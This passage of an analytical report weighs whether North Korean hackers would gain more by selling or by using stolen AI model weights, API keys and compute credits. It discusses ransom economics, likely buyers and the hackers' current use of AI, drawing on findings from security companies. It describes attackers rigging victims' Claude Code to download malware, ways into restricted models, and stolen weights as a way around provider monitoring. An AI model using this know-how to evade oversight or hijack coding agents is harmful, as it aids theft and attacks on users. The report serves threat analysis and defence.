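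An American developer that paid a ransom would also risk a penalty from the US Treasury, which can punish a company for paying someone under sanctions even if the company did not know who the recipient was. A frontier developer would almost certainly bring in the FBI, which would look for signs of North Korean involvement. A ransom of hundreds of millions of dollars is therefore much less likely than one would expect from the arithmetic, although a developer might agree to a smaller one if it believed an ordinary criminal gang had the files.

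No recent attempt to extort an AI company is known to have led to a sale. In May 2026 the gang TeamPCP invited Mistral to buy back its code, and nobody has reported that Mistral did. Australian police arrested two alleged principal members of the gang on 26 August, according to Mon Guide Finance. Three weeks later Mistral code was on sale again. Amir found that it closely resembled the code from May. If it was the same code, the arrests had not taken it out of circulation.

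A breach at Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, began with TeamPCP's attack on the software LiteLLM. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the gang's claim.

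After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects as it investigated whether the hackers had seen its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Paying a ransom could not have prevented these responses, because the customers were reacting to the breach itself. A company in that position has less to gain by paying, especially once its customers know about the breach.

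Other criminals have tried to make victims pay to regain access to their own models. In July 2026 Sysdig found that an attacker it calls JadePuffer had built ransomware for computers that run AI. The program searched for and encrypted about 180 types of file, including model weights and training data. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* says a language model had run the attacker's earlier campaign from start to finish.

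*Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление* (Antipov, 2026) cites Sysdig's estimate that a company would need $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild a typical AI model it uses. A sensible victim would not pay more than that to get the model back, unless the delay from rebuilding it would cost more. Sysdig found no sign that JadePuffer had copied the files, so the attack depended on the victim having no usable backup. A frontier developer surely has backups of its weights, so only the threat of a leak or sale would put pressure on it.

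### Which buyers suit which assets

The table gives a judgement for each combination. An existing market means that other criminals already sell the asset to such buyers, not that North Korea does.

| Buyer | Model weights | API keys | Compute credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies | Possible for an unreleased model; distillation is cheaper and safer for a released one | Plausible through resellers, but for small sums | Unlikely: too small and short-lived for training |
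| Russia or Iran | Possible for hacking or intelligence work, perhaps paid for in goods | Unlikely: free models are more dependable | Unlikely |
| Criminal groups | Rarely: most could not run the model profitably | Yes: an existing market | Yes, once the thief has turned them into AI use |
| The victim | Possible as a ransom, but with no proof of deletion | No: the owner can cancel the key free | No: the provider can cancel the credits |

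North Korea can already reach buyers for stolen API keys and computing credits, but those buyers pay little. A single sale of stolen model weights could bring in much more. The best candidates to buy them are a Chinese or Russian intelligence agency and the company that developed the model. Each would probably want to keep the deal secret, so the most valuable sales would also be the hardest for investigators to find.

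### Evidence of a sale

Investigators could start with the messages between the North Korean sellers and Stormous, which police might obtain by seizing a gang member's computer. The messages may show whether anyone bought the NASA data, what price the sellers asked and why any buyer refused. Several failed sales would suggest that North Korea is as bad at selling data as the Munchables thieves were at laundering ether. A completed sale would show that it can earn money from stolen information as well as from cryptocurrency.

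Evidence of sales to governments is more likely to come from the arms trade. Defectors, captured documents or a broker's correspondence could show Green Pine or another exporter offering software, stolen designs or an AI model alongside its weapons. Investigators who looked only for payments could miss a deal settled in oil, so they would also need to check whether North Korea had received anything unusual from Russia or China soon after a theft.

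Governments could require AI developers to report every ransom demand in confidence, including those they reject. Officials could then compare the sums demanded with the sums paid, and check the hackers' addresses against those already linked to North Korea. At present, a developer that quietly refused or met a ransom demand over its weights would leave no public trace.

The chip rule may provide some indirect evidence about Chinese buyers. If a company lost most of its computing power and its access to American models, but soon released a model that closely resembled an unreleased American one, investigators would have reason to suspect theft. Smuggled chips or better training methods could explain a good model just as well. If the model responded to a secret phrase known only to the American developer, that would be much harder to explain without theft, but investigators still wouldn't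 know whether the company had bought the weights from North Korea or stolen them itself.

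## Whether North Korea gains more by using stolen AI than by selling it

North Korea could give stolen AI to its own hackers instead of having to find a buyer. The gain would depend on how much better the stolen model was than the AI those hackers already have.

### What the hackers do with AI now

TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, two of the groups that steal cryptocurrency, both have ChatGPT accounts, according to the MSMT. In 2025 TraderTraitor also acquired accounts for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service. OpenAI disclosed in February 2025 that North Korean users, some linked to CryptoCore, had used its tools to fix errors in code, gather information on hacking tools and research cryptocurrency. In August, Anthropic reported that North Korean IT workers had used Claude to pass technical interviews and keep programming jobs they could not have done alone. In November, Google (2025) listed North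 Korea among the states whose hackers had tried to use AI for work ranging from researching targets to extracting data.

Each AI company can see only how its own customers use its models. OpenAI cannot see what a hacker asks DeepSeek, and neither company can see the use of a model running on the hacker's own computer.

Microsoft, which tracks the hackers themselves, published *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) on 29 October. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the groups on a four-stage scale. TraderTraitor and two IT worker operations, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, were at the top stage, which means they use AI throughout their work. CryptoCore and Andariel were one stage lower, and Kimsuky was one below that. People still directed all the operations.

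TraderTraitor seems to have caught up quickly. On *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2026) in March, Greg Schlomer of Microsoft named the two IT worker operations as the earliest adopters of AI, in contrast to TraderTraitor and Citrine Sleet. He thought the IT workers were freer to experiment because there are thousands of them and they don't share a set of methods.

Microsoft infers much of this from how fast the hackers worked. In one week in June 2026, TraderTraitor's hackers posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles. In August and September, Andariel made more than 100 documents to trick South Koreans, dozens of them within minutes. AI is a likely explanation for both, but a simple program that fills in a template can also produce documents that fast, and a well-staffed team could invent three companies in a week.

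Some hackers have also used their victims' own AI tools to attack them. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports Google's finding that UNC1069, a suspected North Korean group, had broken into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. Google also blames the group for the Axios attack. According to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*, the hackers used AI to help deceive people and get in, then changed settings so that the victims' coding assistant downloaded malware. As with Binance's internal AI tool, they did not have to buy or steal a model.

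### Free models on Kimsuky's computers

In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, reported that Kimsuky had been running free AI models on its own machines. Genians had spent months tracking the servers Kimsuky uses to control its malware. The hackers also tested software and stored stolen data on these servers, which logged some of what they typed.

Genians found three programs for running AI models without an outside provider. One had created files that appear only after someone starts it. Another had a database that let a model answer questions using a chosen set of documents. A spy agency could use this to search stolen files when it has too few people to read them. The hackers had also collected software for transcribing speech and building AI agents.

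Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained or adapted a model. It found no large training dataset and none of the files that training produces. The hackers had saved Korean-language tutorials on tasks such as transcribing audio, and Genians concluded that they were still learning to fit existing AI into their tools. Hackers at that stage would struggle to run a stolen frontier model that came without its software or documentation. But Microsoft rates Kimsuky below every other North Korean group it assessed, so TraderTraitor may have better engineers.

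The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* describes the local models as a deliberate way to avoid monitoring by commercial providers. That is probably one reason for using them, but the hackers also used commercial services. The logs show one of them writing a question about Microsoft's security software in Korean, translating it with Google Translate and pasting the English into ChatGPT. The logs also contain a request to search some material for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet details, which ends "Please do not do it haphazardly. Thank you", but Genians could not confirm that anyone sent it to an AI.

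The finding about local models comes only from Genians. The Next Web notes that nobody has verified it independently, and Reuters' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) also attributes it only to the company. Genians sells security software and recommends it in the report. It does give specific reasons for blaming North Koreans, including spellings used in the North but not the South. There is separate evidence that Kimsuky uses AI in other ways. *Kimsuky APT43 analysis of the new PebbleDash AppleSeed toolset* reports that the security company Kaspersky found code apparently written by a language model in some of the group's malware. In July 2025 the group used AI-generated images in an attack on a South Korean defence-related institution, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions*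 (2025).

AI has made Kimsuky faster but not more careful. *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* (Genians, 2026) examines 29 bait documents the group used in August. Only 11 were distinct, and some still contained the words "(temporary value)" where a figure should have been. A better model might have left fewer of these gaps, but the hackers would also have left fewer if they had read the documents before sending them.

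### Chips and servers

Little is known about the computers North Korea has for AI. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* summarises a report by the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean research institute. INSS found that some North Korean researchers had used a graphics card that American sanctions bar from the country. The studies described in the article are academic and deal with recognising faces, tracking several moving objects, producing synthetic speech and identifying accents. INSS warns that such research could help hackers steal cryptocurrency, but despite its title, the article gives no example of hackers using the cards.

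The article calls the card a GeForce RTX 2700, probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, which Nvidia introduced in 2018 with eight gigabytes of memory. That is enough to run a small free model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best free model, needs about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed, which is the memory of nearly 190 such cards.

The hackers do not have to run their models in North Korea, though. Many of them work in China, and Andariel already rents servers abroad. A server large enough for a frontier model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is little to a state that steals billions. The difficulty would be getting the chips without attracting attention.

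The hackers could use stolen compute credits to run a free model at someone else's expense. Using the credits to run stolen weights would be riskier, because the hackers would have to copy the files to the servers of a company that might recognise them or cooperate with the FBI.

### How much more North Korea would have to steal

North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025. If a stolen model raised that by 5 percent, it would bring in another $100 million a year, the low end of the price Banerjee imagines for a frontier model's weights. North Korea would not need a buyer, and it could earn the money every year instead of once. The 20 to 30 percent increase that Recorded Future has in mind would bring in $400 million to $600 million a year.

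But a stolen model raises the hackers' income only while it is better than what they could get without stealing. If a free model catches up in three months, a 5 percent rise in income is worth $25 million, rather than the $100 million it would be worth over a full year.

The table shows how much thefts would have to rise during the model's lead to match the proceeds of a sale. The first two prices are the ceilings calculated earlier for an invented buyer, and the third is Banerjee's figure. The last column uses $1 billion a year because North Korea's total is much lower in a year without a theft like Bybit or Binance.

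| Model's lead | Price in a sale | Rise needed if thefts are $2 billion a year | Rise needed if thefts are $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $55 million | 11% | 22% |
| 9 months | $205 million | 14% | 27% |
| 12 months | $100 million | 5% | 10% |

The 5 percent comparison therefore assumes a good year for theft and a model that keeps its lead all year. It also counts stolen cryptocurrency at face value. If freezes and brokers' fees took half of the cryptocurrency, thefts would have to rise by twice as much to bring in the same extra money.

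These increases are still modest for a useful tool, and the prices are high compared with the $25,000 that TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code. If nobody offers more than a few million dollars for a model, even a 1 percent rise in thefts would be worth more than a sale.

### Whether better AI means larger thefts

The most obvious use of AI is to approach more people, but North Korea makes most of its money in other ways. According to the MSMT, CryptoCore's hackers posed as recruiters and managers and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in 2024. CryptoCore stole at least $33.5 million in the 17 months to May 2025, or about $24 million a year. If AI let it approach twice as many people, and the new approaches brought in as much as the old ones, North Korea's income from theft of $2 billion a year would rise by only about 1.2 percent. At the faster rate implied by the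 $82 million CryptoCore had taken by September 2025, the rise would be little more than 2 percent.

TraderTraitor has earned far more by choosing its victims well. At least $2 billion of the $2.58 billion it took between January 2024 and September 2025 came from Bybit, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, three exchanges whose wallet suppliers it had attacked. WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost $230 million in July 2024. A transfer from its wallet needed three approvals from its own staff and one from its supplier, Liminal. Investigators found no sign that the hackers had broken into the three devices WazirX's staff used to approve transfers, so the hackers may have altered what the signers saw, as they later did at Bybit.

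AI might help TraderTraitor research more suppliers and their staff, but exploiting a weak point may be harder than finding one. At least one other North Korean group had also looked into ways of manipulating the Safe web page before the Bybit theft, the MSMT says, but only TraderTraitor is known to have succeeded.

If AI were already making a large difference, the totals might show it. Excluding each year's largest theft, North Korea stole about $880 million in 2024, a little over $540 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026. The high 2026 figure fits the idea that AI is helping. But the total fell in 2025, when the hackers were already using ChatGPT, and a few large thefts can account for most of a year's total. The counts also come from three different organizations. The figures neither show nor rule out a 20 percent rise due to AI.

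There are also three reasons to doubt that *stolen* AI would add much, even if AI in general does.

**Ordinary AI may already give the hackers most of what they would gain from using stolen AI.** They can open accounts under false names and download free models. They can also use free hacking software such as ARTEX, which a Chinese researcher released in July 2026. It directs AI agents that look for ways into a network and then try them. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) reports that the researcher took the code down in October, after others had copied it. Andariel and another North Korean group, Pearl Sleet, began using ARTEX that month.

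ARTEX can go from first examining a network to controlling parts of it within minutes, but Microsoft says it uses only known techniques. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that the state hackers use it to speed up work they already did. ARTEX also sends conspicuous bursts of traffic unless its users hide them. This would have made it poorly suited to the Binance theft, in which the hackers stayed on the network unnoticed for weeks.

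A stolen API key might still help the hackers hide, because the provider would see the victim's name on the account. When the provider cut off one key, they could switch to another. This would help them keep using AI but would not give them a better model.

**The largest thefts have depended on deceiving people.** The $50 million theft from Radiant Capital in October 2024, for example, began when a hacker from Citrine Sleet posed as a former contractor and asked a developer for feedback on a document. An ordinary chatbot can research a contractor and imitate their writing style. A stronger model might do this slightly better, but the hacker must still pick a person who has the right access and will open the file.

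**Laundering may limit North Korea's income more than theft does.** If the launderers need until 2028 to convert the money from Binance, another $100 million in stolen cryptocurrency would have to wait behind it. AI can automate transfers between wallets, but it cannot supply more brokers who hold yuan. This favors selling a model, since a government could pay in oil or weapons parts, which North Korea would not have to launder.

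### When a restricted model would add something

Stolen AI would be worth more to the hackers if it could do something free models cannot. Free models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, about twice the gap Raschka found on general tests.

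In June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If free models take seven months to catch up, a thief who gained access in April would have had an advantage until about November. At $2 billion a year, North Korea steals about $1.2 billion in seven months, so a 5 percent increase in thefts over that period would have been worth $58 million.

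In June, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. After that, a stolen Mythos account would have had little advantage over an ordinary one for writing a recruiter's message, but it would still have been useful for work that the safeguards blocked, such as attacking software.

Such a model would probably help North Korea most with thefts that exploit flaws in code instead of deceiving employees. Patrick cites figures from CertiK showing that flaws in code accounted for $130.2 million of the $172.5 million that hackers of all kinds took from the cryptocurrency industry in November 2025. One month may not be typical, but the figures suggest that hackers can make a lot of money this way. A model that was good at exploiting flaws could let groups that lack TraderTraitor's skill at deceiving people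 carry out these thefts.

In March, Schlomer said he knew of no case in which the North Korean hackers under discussion had used AI to look for flaws. By May, Google had reported that hackers in general were using AI to exploit flaws, so North Korea's hackers may have started since March.

Defenders can use these models too. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could fix their software first, and a hacker with the same model would then find fewer flaws. Small cryptocurrency projects are less likely to get early access, even though some hold hundreds of millions of dollars.

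Recorded Future lists three ways into a restricted model: a contractor's employee who misuses genuine access, a fake employee, and an attack on a supplier. North Korea has long experience with the last two. But when a model runs on Anthropic's own computers, Anthropic can watch what users do and cut them off. Recorded Future recommends monitoring early users more closely and setting traps that reveal intruders. A hacker who asked Mythos to attack an exchange would be making the kind of request Anthropic is most likely to look for.

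Stolen weights would avoid this monitoring, but the hackers would need a large server and engineers who could get an unfamiliar model to work. Stealing weights to use them therefore makes the most sense when the model is far better at hacking than others and its developer does not plan to release it, and little sense when the developer will sell anyone an account.

### Telling use from sale

Investigators are unlikely to detect the use of a stolen model by counting North Korea's thefts. TraderTraitor carried out 14 in the 21 months that the MSMT covered. A 25 percent rise would add three or four over the same period, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. A change of method would be easier to detect. If North Korean groups that had always relied on fake recruiters suddenly began to exploit previously unknown flaws in cryptocurrency software, while other hackers did not,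 a new AI model would be one plausible reason.

If the hackers had stolen access to a restricted model, its developer's records should help show whether they meant to use it or sell it. Weeks of requests about a particular exchange's software would suggest that they were using the model themselves. A few impressive demonstrations followed by no further requests would look more like an attempt to convince a buyer. A very large number of questions on every subject would suggest that someone was collecting answers to train another model.

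Hardware purchases would help show whether hackers who stole model weights meant to use them or sell them. A seller needs only somewhere to store the files, while a user needs chips with enough memory to run the model. If a North Korean buyer or a Chinese front company tried to obtain a server with such chips soon after a theft, the hackers probably meant to run the model.

The best evidence would come from the hackers' own computers. Genians could tell from the files left behind that Kimsuky had started a local model and not merely downloaded the program. Investigators who gained access to one of TraderTraitor's servers could look for the same signs, and a developer could check whether the server held one of its own models. Investigators could infer use from records of the model answering questions about exchanges, or a sale from messages about a price.
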